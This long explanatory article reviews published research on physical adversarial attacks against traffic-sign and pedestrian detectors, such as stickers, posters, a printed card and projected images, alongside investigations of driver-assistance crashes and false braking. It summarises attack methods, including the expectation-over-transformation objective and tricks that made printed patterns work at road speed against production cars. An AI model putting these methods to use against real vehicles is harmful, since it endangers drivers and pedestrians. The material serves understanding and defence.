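Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, altered 100 photographs of stop signs with three published methods, including the fast gradient sign method. They printed the cropped signs on A4 paper, photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, and ran YOLO on the new photographs. At 0.5 metres, the most effective method cut the share of signs detected from 65% to 29%. At 1.5 metres, YOLO detected 27% of the signs altered by that method and 28% of the unaltered ones. The researchers explained that the patterns were too fine for the camera to pick up from further away. The comparison at 1.5 metres is weaker evidence than it looks, because YOLO also missed nearly three quarters of the unaltered signs.

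Lu and colleagues then fixed large prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. The detector rarely misclassified an altered sign. In one run it labelled the sign a sports ball, but only for two frames. They argued that a majority vote over many frames would outweigh such errors, and that adversarial patterns might prove "a curiosity with little practical impact" unless someone could build one that worked from most viewpoints.

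In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017; published 2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers that resembled graffiti on a real stop sign. They had computed the sticker pattern to make a classifier label the sign "Speed Limit 45". The classifier gave that label from all 15 camera positions they tried, at distances of 1.5 to 12 metres and angles of up to 60 degrees. In video from a car moving at up to 20 mph, it gave the same label in 84.8% of the sampled frames. It labelled an ordinary stop sign correctly in every frame.

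The scores varied widely, from 0.37 to 0.79 for the 45 mph stickers alone. A second classifier, trained mostly on German signs, read a similarly altered stop sign as "Speed Limit 80" from 12 of the 15 positions, with scores of at least 0.95 at every distance of 6 metres or more. At 4.6 metres, it gave "Speed Limit 80" a score of 0.98 from straight ahead and "Stop" a score of 0.90 from 15 degrees to the side. Both scores were high, so a system could not have used them to tell which label was wrong. A subtler attack on a right-turn sign produced wrong labels with scores between 0.13 and 0.52, so a threshold could have rejected most of them.

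Lu's group then ran two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the photographs and videos of the altered stop signs. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that may contain an object and then classifies each region. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017), they report that both detectors found the sign in every published photograph and, in the videos, found altered signs about as well as ordinary ones.

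Both results can be right because the two groups tested different systems. Eykholt and colleagues cropped each image to the sign by hand before classifying it. Cropping and resizing make near and distant signs fill the frame equally, which removes much of the effect of distance. A detector has to locate the sign on its own, and its boxes rarely fit exactly, so the pattern's size and position vary each time. The detector also uses the sign's surroundings and more pixels. The classifiers worked on images of 32 by 32 pixels, while each YOLO prediction drew on at least 64 by 64.

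When Eykholt and colleagues later tested looser, partly random crops, the average rates at which the two classifiers gave the chosen wrong label fell to 70% and 60%. Journalists did not always distinguish classifiers from detectors. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers trick Tesla's Autopilot into veering towards oncoming traffic* states that such stickers had tricked a self-driving car, although the experiment used classifiers that the researchers had built themselves. Lu and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet shown a printed pattern that fooled a detector, but they did not claim that detectors were immune.

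### Optimizing over many simulated views

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) recalls that the fragility of the early patterns led some researchers to dismiss physical attacks altogether. The early methods searched for a change that worked on one fixed image, so there was no reason for it to survive a turn of the camera. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, changed what the search was looking for. Their method, expectation over transformation, seeks a single altered image x′ that works on average over a whole family T of transformations t, such as rotating, resizing or darkening the image:

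maximize over x′:  E_t[ln P(y | t(x′))] − λ · E_t[d(t(x′), t(x))]

Here x is the original image, y is the wrong label the attacker wants, and P is the network's score for that label. E_t is the average over transformations drawn at random from T. The distance d measures how different the altered and original images look after the same transformation, and λ sets how heavily the search penalizes that difference. In practice, the search draws a new batch of random transformations at each step and adjusts the image to improve the average.

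Expectation over transformation favours patterns that work across many views because it maximises the average logarithm of the wrong label's score. Suppose one pattern gives the wrong label a score of 0.99 in one view but 0.01 in three others, for an average logarithm of about −3.46. Another pattern gives it 0.6 in all four views, for an average of about −0.51. An attack optimised for the first view alone would produce the first pattern, whereas expectation over transformation would produce the second.

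Athalye and colleagues altered 1,000 photographs to make a classifier give a chosen wrong label, then tested each under 1,000 random transformations. On average, the classifier gave the chosen label 96.4% of the time. They extended the method to solid objects by treating the rendering of a 3D model from a random viewpoint as another transformation. They 3D-printed a turtle with a computed surface pattern and photographed it 100 times from varied viewpoints. The classifier labelled it "rifle" in 82 photographs, gave another wrong label in 16, and labelled it "turtle" in two. A baseball patterned to be labelled "espresso" received that label in 59 of 100 photographs. Patterns that work from a wider range of views generally require larger changes to the object, so they tend to be visible.

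Eykholt and colleagues had used a similar average to design their stickers. They mixed simulated changes with real photographs of signs at different distances and angles, because simulation might miss physical effects. They also penalized colours that a printer could not reproduce.

### Stop signs that detectors missed

The first group to report a printed pattern that fooled a detector had earlier doubted that this was possible. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017), they filmed 22 approaches to stop signs and searched for one pattern that lowered Faster R-CNN's average stop-sign score across many frames. When they inserted the patterns into video digitally, the detector missed nearly all the signs. Printed versions were much less effective. Two of the three designs had little effect, and the third, which was far more extreme, reduced detection to 78 of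 209 frames, compared with 151 of 205 for an ordinary sign nearby.

The same experiments suggested that large patterns work differently from tiny ones. Halving an image's resolution and enlarging it again restored detection in all ten images that had been attacked individually with tiny changes. The same treatment raised detection only from 1 to 8 of 110 frames when the pattern had been computed over many views. Lu and colleagues suspected that tiny changes work because many small numerical effects add up, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument, and that large patterns resemble something the network has learned to recognize. That would explain why the large patterns survive blurring.

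In *ShapeShifter*, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) pointed out that the successful sign in the earlier work was hard even for a person to see against its background. They applied expectation over transformation to Faster R-CNN. Because this detector can propose several overlapping regions for one sign, they had to make it misclassify all of them. They changed only the red part of the sign, not the white letters, and people could still read it easily.

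The researchers photographed the printed signs indoors from 15 positions, at distances of 1.5 to 12 metres, and ignored detections with scores below 0.3. The detector classified a sign designed to pass as a person as one from 13 positions, with scores of 0.41 to 0.93. It classified another sign, designed only to avoid being recognized, as a clock with a score of 0.99 from all seven positions between 3 and 6 metres. From 7.6 metres, it classified the same sign as a stop sign with a score of 0.91.

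Chen and colleagues then drove towards the signs in a car park at 5 to 15 mph, starting about 60 metres away, with an ordinary stop sign beside each altered one. Across three videos totalling 1,217 frames, Faster R-CNN found the ordinary sign in every frame and correctly identified an altered sign in one. A majority vote over frames, which Lu and colleagues had expected to protect a car, would have failed in all three videos. Most of the errors were misses, with the detector reporting nothing at the altered sign in 859 frames. The wrong labels it reported, such as "person" and "sports ball", mostly had medium scores. The near-certain "clock" label from the indoor photographs did not appear in the drive-by results.

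These patterns rarely fooled detectors they were not designed to fool. When Chen and colleagues tested seven other detectors on the 15 indoor photographs of the "clock" sign, six found a stop sign in every photograph and the seventh found one in 12 of them. An attacker who did not know which network a car used would have had little success with that design.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) also turned to detectors in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*. They found that their earlier patterns failed once the sign moved to another part of the image, which supports Lu's account of the difference. They added random positions and rotations to the search, and lowered the highest stop-sign score that YOLOv2 gave anywhere in the picture. They tested a poster that covered the whole sign and a pair of rectangular stickers, filming each from 9 metres away until the sign left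 the picture. The table gives the share of frames in which each detector missed the sign.

| | YOLOv2, indoors | YOLOv2, outdoors | Faster R-CNN, indoors | Faster R-CNN, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster | 85.6% | 72.5% | 85.9% | 40.2% |
| Stickers | 85.0% | 63.5% | 58.9% | 18.9% |

The researchers computed the patterns on YOLOv2 alone, so the Faster R-CNN figures measure how well the attacks transferred to another detector. Outdoor light and background weakened every attack and weakened the transferred ones most. Faster R-CNN ran with a high detection threshold of 0.8, which made the attack easier.

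The same paper describes an early example of an "appearing attack", in which an adversarial pattern makes a detector report an object that is not there. With several copies of a sticker on a cupboard and an office wall, YOLOv2 reported stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video. Eykholt and colleagues left open whether any of these attacks would affect a complete driving system.

### Hidden people, and tests at road speed

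Stop signs are easier targets than people in one respect, because they all look alike. People differ in clothes, build and posture, and have no fixed place for a pattern. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, computed a pattern for a card about 40 centimetres square that a person holds in front of the body. They had security cameras in mind, but detecting pedestrians from a car poses the same problem.

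YOLOv2 gives each box one score for containing any object and a separate score for each class. Thys and colleagues made patterns to lower either kind of score. With a pattern that lowered only the score for the class "person", the detector still found 77.58% of people. Attacks on the class score tended to make it assign people to another class, and one pattern came to resemble a teddy bear. Lowering the score for containing any object worked far better, and the detector found only 26.46% of people. It found 87.14% when the card showed random noise, so covering part of the body explains little of the effect.

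Those figures come from patterns the researchers pasted into test photographs. They also filmed people holding a printed card and judged that it worked well when held in the right position, but gave no success rate. The pattern did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN.

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Seeing isn't Believing*, tested hiding and appearing attacks over longer distances, up to 25 metres and 60 degrees to either side. They filmed with phones and ran YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN on the recordings. Stickers meant to hide a stop sign worked best from far away, succeeding against YOLOv3 in an average of 89% of frames at 20 to 25 metres, compared with 70% at 10 to 15 metres. At the longer distance, YOLOv3 also missed an unaltered sign in about 15% of frames, so the stickers do not account for the whole 89%. Posters meant to be detected as a stop sign worked best at close range. On a cloudy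 day they succeeded in over 98% of frames at 5 to 10 metres, but they became less reliable at long range and wide angles.

Distance changes which details a camera can resolve, so Zhao and colleagues combined two patterns in one poster, one for long range and one for short. Their hiding attack gained more from computing the stickers against scenes where stop signs normally stand instead of random backgrounds, which raised success against YOLOv3 from 31% to 53% of frames. Interfering with the network's intermediate layers as well as its final output raised the figure to 60%. A stop sign was also easier to hide without its pole. These results suggest that detectors use an object's surroundings as evidence, as Lu and colleagues had argued.

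In the road tests, a passenger filmed the signs from a car. At 30 km/h on a straight road, the hiding attack succeeded in 72% of frames and the appearing attack in 76%. At a crossroads, the figures were 60% and 78%. Results at 6 km/h were similar, so the patterns still worked at ordinary town speeds. Long unbroken runs of errors affect a tracker more than the overall average does. In their best outdoor stretch of 100 frames (about 3.3 seconds), most pattern styles fooled YOLOv3 in at least 93% of frames.

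How well an attack worked on other detectors depended on the detector used to design it. Patterns meant to hide objects fooled other detectors outdoors in 58% to 78% of frames when computed on Faster R-CNN, but mostly in less than 20% when computed on YOLOv3. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes a dotted sticker placed on the camera instead of on a road sign, an attack that would require access to the car.

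No car steered or braked in response to a detection in any of these experiments. The detectors were publicly available and trained on everyday photographs, and Chen and colleagues noted that a system built for safety would probably have no reason to recognize sports balls. Wang, Xie and colleagues tested such patterns on production cars some years later.

### Lane marks and a speed sign on cars already on sale

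Security researchers at Keen Security Lab, part of the Chinese technology company Tencent, reported in *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) that stickers on the road surface caused Autopilot to misjudge the lane and steer into the one for oncoming traffic. The car was a Model S 75 and the researchers used three small stickers, according to CyberScoop's *'Small stickers' were enough to trick a Tesla's autopilot*.

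The lab had first tried to make the system miss a real lane, and judged its lane recognition to have "good robustness". Leftlane News' *Researchers use 'small stickers' on road to send Tesla Autopilot off course* connects the two results. Tesla presumably trained the network on many broken and partly hidden lane lines so that it would follow worn markings. A network that can detect a real lane from faint markings is also more likely to detect a false one from faint markings. Engineers face the same trade-off when they set a detector's threshold.

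Nexa's mailing-list post *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* quotes Keen Lab's description of painting three tiny squares into a picture from the car's camera. The vision software recognized the squares as a lane "with a high degree of confidence". This is some direct evidence of confidence, but it comes from an edited picture. On the road, the evidence of confidence is that the car followed the false lane.

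Tesla replied that the researchers had altered the car's surroundings and that this was "not a real-world concern", as SlashGear's *Tesla Autopilot Hack Raises New Self-Driving Car Concerns* reports. InsideEVs' *Hackers Cause Tesla Model S To Steer Itself Into Oncoming Lane* adds that Tesla expects the driver to take over if the car fails to recognize a lane. The reply is reasonable for a driver assistance system with an attentive driver, but it is about who should correct the error, and in it Tesla does not dispute that the software made the error. The researchers also switched on a Tesla's automatic wipers by showing the camera images of water. Electrek quotes Tesla's objection that drivers would not face a television screen directly in front of the windscreen.

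McAfee, a computer security company, tested altered speed signs in *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). Its researchers began with computed stickers and simplified them until a short strip of black tape was enough to fool the camera in a 2016 Tesla. The tape lengthened the middle bar of the 3 on a 35 mph sign. The camera read the sign as 85, and the car began accelerating towards that speed under cruise control until the driver braked.

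The affected cars were 2016 Model S and Model X vehicles with a camera system built around the EyeQ3 chip from Mobileye, a supplier to many carmakers. Tesla had stopped fitting Mobileye hardware to new cars in late 2016, and a newer Mobileye camera did not make the error in McAfee's tests. Mobileye replied that a person could also misread the altered sign, and that self-driving cars would use maps and other data as well as the camera. The first point is partly fair, because the tape did make the 3 look more like an 8. But a person would also have noticed that 85 mph made no sense on that road, and these cars accepted the number without checking whether it was plausible. McAfee could not read the camera's internal score, so high confidence is again an inference, here from the display and the acceleration.

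### Projected people and signs that last half a second

A picture of a person can fool a detector without any computed pattern. In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues projected images onto roads and other surfaces and inserted road signs into advertisements on a digital billboard. They called these images phantoms and tested them on a Tesla Model X and on the Mobileye 630, an add-on camera that warns the driver but does not steer or brake. When they projected an image of a pedestrian onto the road, the Tesla slowed from 18 to 14 mph. A stop sign that appeared briefly in a billboard advertisement made the Tesla stop in the road. The Mobileye device gave false notifications in response to phantom road signs.

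A sign displayed for 0.42 seconds reliably fooled the Tesla, and an eighth of a second was enough to fool the Mobileye device. At 30 frames per second, those displays last about 13 and 4 frames. A tracker that requires 6 steady frames before following an object would filter out the shorter display but not the longer one. Requiring more frames would filter out more phantoms but would also delay braking for a real pedestrian who steps into the road.

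A flat image can fool a detector because detectors respond to shapes, colours and textures, and a good picture of a person has the same ones as a real person. Training does not penalize the detector for reporting a person in a picture, since it learned to recognize people from photographs. The label fits the picture, but no real person is there. The same mismatch occurs with the flat pictures of vehicles that Wang, He and colleagues inserted into road scenes.

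The Tesla also had radar, which could in principle have contradicted the camera. Nassi and colleagues attributed the car's behaviour to a cautious policy of treating a visible object as real even when other sensors do not confirm it. The policy makes sense because radar can miss a real pedestrian, and needless braking is usually less dangerous than hitting someone. However, adding a sensor does not remove false detections unless the software lets that sensor's readings override the camera's.

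The researchers proposed a set of checks that use only the camera. After the detector reports an object, four small networks each examine one aspect of it:

- The light network checks whether the object is unnaturally bright or dim for something that reflects the light around it.
- The context network looks at the surroundings with the object itself blanked out, and judges whether such an object belongs there.
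- The surface network looks for texture that should not be on a real sign, such as bricks or leaves showing through a projection.
- The depth network compares successive frames, because parts of a real scene at different distances shift by different amounts as the car moves.

A fifth network combines the four results. Keeping the four checks separate prevents the system from relying on a single cue, such as brightness, that an attacker could imitate. In the researchers' tests, the system had a true positive rate of 0.994 with a false positive rate of zero. They developed it mainly on road signs, and it could make more errors in conditions unlike those in their recordings. The checks examine only objects that the detector has already reported, so they cannot recover a pedestrian hidden from the detector by a printed card, and they would have nothing to examine on a wall painted to look like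 open road.

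## 2016 to 2024: misread scenes on public roads and the move to cameras alone

In the best-documented crashes, the cars encountered scenes nobody had designed, involving an ordinary truck, a woman pushing a bicycle and parked fire engines. They either failed to recognize these or recognized them too late. Investigators could often obtain the car's own records, which are better evidence than its display or its movements. But their published reports give no confidence scores, so high confidence is again an inference.

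### Williston: a white trailer across the road

On 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a truck turned left across a highway in front of a Tesla Model S running on Autopilot. The car passed under the white semitrailer at 74 mph, and the impact sheared off the car's roof and killed the driver. In *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the NTSB found no sign in the car's data that the car had identified the truck as either a moving hazard or a stationary object. Autopilot did not slow the car, the collision warning did not sound and the emergency brakes did not engage.

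The car had a forward-facing camera and radar. Tesla had designed the collision software to recognize slow, stopped or braking vehicles ahead in the same lane. If the camera detected something in the car's path but could not classify it as a vehicle, the emergency brakes would engage only if the radar detected it too. The NTSB concluded that the system was not designed to identify a truck crossing the car's path.

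Other carmakers' systems had the same limit. NHTSA (2017) closed its own investigation after almost seven months without finding a defect. It asked a dozen manufacturers and several suppliers, and none said that their emergency brakes in cars up to the 2016 model year were designed for crossing traffic. On a test track, neither a Tesla nor a Mercedes responded effectively to vehicles crossing its path.

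Tesla gave two explanations of what the car had perceived. In a blog post quoted by Electrek, the company wrote that neither Autopilot nor the driver noticed the trailer's white side against a brightly lit sky. DW's *Tesla admits first self-driving auto fatality* (2016) reported this as a failure of the camera. Later, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autopilot Fatality* (2016), Tesla indicated that the system had mistaken the high, wide side of the trailer for an overhead sign. The system missed the trailer and gave it no score in the first account, but detected and misclassified it in the second. Investigators could not tell which account was correct from the camera images they recovered, because the images did not show the crash. Glare is unlikely to have dazzled the camera, since the sun was high and behind the car and a witness said glare was not a problem.

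The truck was in the driver's view for up to 10.4 seconds. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip and detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds in that time. The NTSB blamed the truck driver for failing to give way and the car's driver for relying too much on the automation. It also found that Autopilot's design contributed by letting the driver disengage from driving for so long. The owner's manual limited automatic steering to highways with entry and exit ramps, but the software allowed it on this road, which had ordinary junctions.

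### Tempe: a pedestrian whose track kept disappearing

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. The NTSB reports that none of these sensors registered a fault during the trip. The system first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres away.

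Uber's software classed objects as vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists or "other". It predicted each object's path from its past positions and a goal typical of its class. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, the goal was to continue along that lane. The software assigned no goal to an object classed as "other" and predicted that it would stay where it was. Whenever an object's class changed, the software treated it as new and did not use its past positions.

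| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
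| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The software needed at least two positions to detect that someone was walking sideways, and it discarded her earlier positions each time it changed her class. At a normal walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, a person covers 4.2 metres in three seconds, about the width of one lane on that road, so the sensors had recorded enough to show that she was crossing. When a label lasted long enough for a new track to form, the software combined the track with the goal for that label and predicted that she would travel along the left lane, parallel to the car. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

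The changing labels were a sign of uncertainty, regardless of each label's score. A planner could have responded by slowing the car. Uber's planner instead used the latest label, and the system discarded the earlier labels along with the old positions.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the woman. By 1.2 seconds, it could no longer do so and detected an emergency. It then delayed braking for one second, a feature Uber called action suppression. Uber had added the delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The delay gave the system time to check that the hazard was real and gave the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the delay began. The car travelled about 19 metres during that second. Even then the software did not brake hard, because Uber allowed hard braking only when it could prevent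 the crash altogether. The software sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact and began to plan a gradual slowdown. The operator, who had been streaming a television show on a phone, looked up about a second before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

More kinds of sensor did not prevent this crash, because the error arose in the software that classified and tracked what the sensors had detected. The Volvo's simpler, factory-fitted emergency braking might have done better, but Uber had switched it off, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movement with that system on. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally.

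Uber later removed action suppression and changed its software to keep an object's past positions when reclassifying it. In the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber says that in a simulation, the new software classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, which leaves more time to correct an error.

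### Parked fire engines, the moon and a truckload of traffic lights

In August 2021 NHTSA began investigating Teslas that had hit stationary emergency vehicles while on Autopilot. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2022), a summary from its defects office, covers 16 crashes into emergency and road-maintenance vehicles. Where video existed, the scene had been visible for an average of 8 seconds. The collision warning sounded in most of the crashes, but only just before impact, and the emergency brakes engaged in about half, so many of these errors were late detections rather than complete misses. Eleven of the 16 crashes happened before Tesla began selling cars without radar in May 2021, so radar had not solved the problem.

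NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) widens the review to 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, person or obstacle in its path, and 14 people died. Investigators could determine how long the hazard had been visible in 109 cases, and it was at least five seconds in 59 of them. The agency found that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive, but it did not establish why the software recognized each stopped vehicle so late. Tesla recalled the system in December 2023, and NHTSA closed the investigation but opened another into whether the recall had worked.

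Drivers have also filmed harmless errors that are easier to interpret. In July 2021, one driver posted a video in which a Tesla's display repeatedly showed a low, yellowish moon as an amber traffic light. The driver said the car kept trying to slow down. A video from the previous month shows a Tesla following a truck that carried unlit traffic lights, while the car's display drew one traffic light after another on the road ahead. The moon was a common kind of false detection, in which the system mislabeled a round yellow light. The lights on the truck were real traffic lights, but the system wrongly treated them as fixed beside the road. Both errors lasted for many frames, so requiring several frames to agree would not have removed them.

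### Radar, and the case for removing it

Four months after the Williston crash, Tesla planned to rely more on radar, but radar produced many false alarms. Fortune (2016) reported from Tesla's announcement that the bottom of a soda can on the road can look like a large and dangerous object to radar. Radar of that period could detect which lane an object was in but not how high above the road it was. 4brad's *Tesla Radar, MobilEye fight and the Comma One $1,000 add-on-box* explains that a stalled car and an overhead sign therefore looked much the same, and a car could not brake for every sign and bridge. Electrek describes Tesla's plan to compare radar snapshots taken a tenth of a second apart with the car's speed and expected path. The company would also use its fleet to list harmless signs and bridges, and would let radar trigger braking only once the data showed that false braking would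 be rare.

In May 2021 Tesla began building the Model 3 and Model Y for North America without radar and limited some Autopilot features at first, Electrek reported. The Model S and Model X followed in February 2022. According to Teslarati, some owners of older cars said that service centres had disconnected their radar. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had called radar one of the last "crutches" the company wanted to drop, Claims Journal (2021) reported.

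Musk mainly argues that sensors can contradict each other. In an August 2025 post that Futurism quotes, he asked, "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" He said Tesla had turned off its radars to increase safety.

Combining a camera with a radar involves a tradeoff between missed obstacles and false stops. Suppose the camera misses 1% of obstacles and the radar misses 10%, and that their errors are independent. If the car brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle, it misses only 0.01 × 0.10, or 0.1%, of obstacles. But it also brakes for both sensors' false alarms. If the camera produces one every 1,000 hours and the radar one every 10 hours, the car brakes needlessly about every 10 hours. Braking only when both sensors agree eliminates nearly all of these false stops, but the car then misses 1 − 0.99 × 0.90, or about 11%, of obstacles, compared with 1% for the camera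 alone.

Tesla had used versions of both rules. The Williston car would brake for an object it could not classify only if its camera and radar agreed. The Tesla in *Phantom of the ADAS* slowed for a projected pedestrian based on its camera, without confirmation from the radar. If the radar were as poor as the one in the example, a designer limited to these two rules might reasonably remove the radar. But a system can instead weight each sensor's output by its reliability in the current conditions, for instance by giving radar more weight in fog. That requires good estimates of uncertainty, which are difficult to obtain from either sensor.

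Critics argue that Tesla could have fitted a better radar instead of giving up useful information because its existing one was poor. Electrek published a private message in which Musk conceded that "a very high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision" but said that no such radar existed. Electrek says it pointed one out to him and received no reply. In the message, Musk objected only to the quality of the available radar, which is a narrower argument than his 2025 objection to disagreement between sensors as such.

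There is less evidence about how the change affected safety. InsideEVs' *Elon Musk Overruled Tesla Engineers Who Said Removing Radar Would Be Problematic* summarizes a Washington Post investigation that drew on interviews with nearly a dozen former employees, test drivers, officials and other experts, and reported more crashes and near misses after the change. Such interviews cannot show how much removing radar contributed to any increase. Fortune (2021) reported that Consumer Reports and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety were withdrawing their top ratings from the affected cars after NHTSA stopped listing features such as automatic emergency braking for them. Both groups require such features for a top rating, and they did not base the decision on a test in which cameras alone did worse.

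Waymo's driverless taxis are the main counterexample to Musk's argument. They combine cameras with lidar and radar, and by 2025 they were carrying passengers in five US cities, while Tesla's new service in Austin still had safety monitors in its cars, according to Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan*. Musk said Waymo's cars could not drive on highways because their sensors conflicted, but Futurism points out that Waymo had been testing them on highways since 2024. Waymo's record shows that a working system can reconcile several sensors, but not how much each sensor contributes, because the two companies' cars also differ in software and in where they operate. Cameras also have difficulty in glare and fog, which NHTSA began to investigate separately in October 2024.

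### Braking for nothing

Late in 2021, Tesla owners began to complain that their cars braked suddenly on open roads. NHTSA had received 99 complaints by the end of the year and 314 by 16 February 2022, when it opened an investigation into about 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. It closed the case on 29 June 2026. After removing duplicates, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) counts 25,900 incidents, most of them from Tesla's records, and no crashes or injuries.

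In a typical complaint, the car lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, with no vehicle ahead in its lane. Many drivers described sunny weather and shadows on the road. The slowing came from cruise control, Autopilot or Tesla's more advanced Full Self-Driving system, not from the separate emergency brakes, which sound a warning when they engage. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the slowing.

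NHTSA found that some of the behaviour in Tesla's data coincided with the mid-2021 switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone. This fits the critics' view that radar could have shown that the road was empty. But timing is weak evidence of cause, and the agency noted that complaints also rose and fell with recalls and press coverage. Tesla released two software updates in February and March 2022 to address the braking. Reports later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026, so camera-only cars can evidently have far fewer false braking events than the early ones did.

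NHTSA closed the case because the demonstrated hazard was low, but said that the closure did not rule out a defect. It did not report whether the updates had made the cars slower to brake for real obstacles, which is the usual side effect of reducing false stops.

### What fewer false stops cost

A detector examines so many frames that even a tiny error rate produces frequent false alarms. A camera running at 36 frames a second produces 36 × 3,600 = 129,600 frames an hour. If one frame in a million contains a false alarm, the average time between false alarms is

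1,000,000 / 129,600 ≈ 7.7 hours

Someone who drives an hour a day would experience a false alarm about every eight days. If all 695,000 cars in NHTSA's investigation were driven an hour a day, they would produce about 90,000 false alarms daily.

Engineers can raise the score at which the car acts, but some real obstacles don't score highly. Suppose the logits of real obstacles follow a bell curve centred on 3, and the highest logit from empty road in each frame follows one centred on −3, both with a standard deviation of 1. These invented figures describe a good detector, because the two curves barely overlap.

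| Score needed to brake | Average time between false alarms | Real obstacles missed in a given frame |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 7.7 hours | 11% |
| 0.93 | 770 hours | 35% |
| 0.95 | 7,700 hours | 50% |

Making false alarms a thousand times rarer raises the miss rate from about one in nine to one in two. Only a better detector, which moves the curves further apart, can reduce both kinds of error at once.

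Requiring several frames to agree removes only some false alarms, because a shadow that looks like an obstacle in one frame usually still looks like one in the next. If each false frame has a 90% chance of being followed by another, a rule that needs six in a row lets through 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the false alarms, and the time between them rises only from 7.7 to about 13 hours. If errors in successive frames were independent, two false alarms in a row would occur once in a trillion frames, or every 7.7 million hours.

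The same rule delays braking for real obstacles. At 74 mph, the speed of the Williston car, the car travels 5.5 metres in six frames, which is the minimum delay even if the detector finds the obstacle in every frame. If it finds the obstacle in 80% of frames, independently, getting six in a row takes 14 frames on average, or 13 metres. If it finds the obstacle in only half of them, the average rises to 126 frames, or 3.5 seconds, and the car travels about 116 metres. Uber's one-second pause in Tempe was a cruder version of this trade-off, because it delayed braking by a fixed time in every emergency to reduce needless stops.

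False stops have done less harm in NHTSA's records than misses and late detections. The agency linked no collisions to the 25,900 braking incidents, but counted 14 deaths in the 211 frontal crashes. The two investigations covered different cars and years, so the figures can't be compared as rates. They still suggest that designers should accept some false stops to avoid a miss. But if false stops are too frequent, drivers may learn to press the accelerator whenever the car brakes unexpectedly, and may do so when the obstacle is real.

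### Objects that detectors had rarely seen

A lower threshold helps only if the detector gives the obstacle a noticeable score. CODA, a dataset released in 2022, tests this with 1,500 real driving scenes chosen because they contain unusual objects, about four per scene and from more than 30 categories. Standard detectors trained on large collections of road images had an average recall of no more than 12.8%. Recall is the share of the objects present that a detector finds, and the average covers several requirements for how closely the box must fit, so loosely placed boxes also lower the result. The scenes were selected for their difficulty, so the figure is a poor guide to how often a car will miss something on an ordinary journey. A detector designed to find objects outside its list of classes also failed to identify the new ones reliably.

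Newer tests evaluate models that answer questions about an image in words. In CODA-LM, a 2024 benchmark built on CODA's scenes, OpenAI's GPT-4V still handled unusual objects poorly, though much stronger models have appeared since. A smaller model that the benchmark's creators had trained on such scenes scored about 21 points higher than GPT-4V at describing individual objects. The gain came from training on similar scenes, and in Alcorn and colleagues' experiment, training on difficult poses helped much less with objects the training had not covered.

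## 2022 to 2026: how well printed attacks work on cars people can buy

Stickers and posters played no part in the crashes and false stops on public roads, and for years nobody knew how often they would fool a car on sale. Researchers had tested most printed patterns on detectors that anyone can download. Carmakers keep their detectors secret and train them on different images, and other software decides which detections reach the driver. Wang, Xie and colleagues counted six earlier studies that had used printed patterns to hide or fake traffic signs in physical tests. Two of them included a commercial car, and each of those tested only one model. Wang's group ran a larger test and presented it in February 2025.

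### Thirty combinations on a car-park roof

The researchers borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They had agreed with the manufacturers not to identify the cars, so they list five models (the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) and say that four of them were tested. One car recognized only stop signs, two recognized only speed limit signs, and one recognized both, which gave the researchers five functions to attack.

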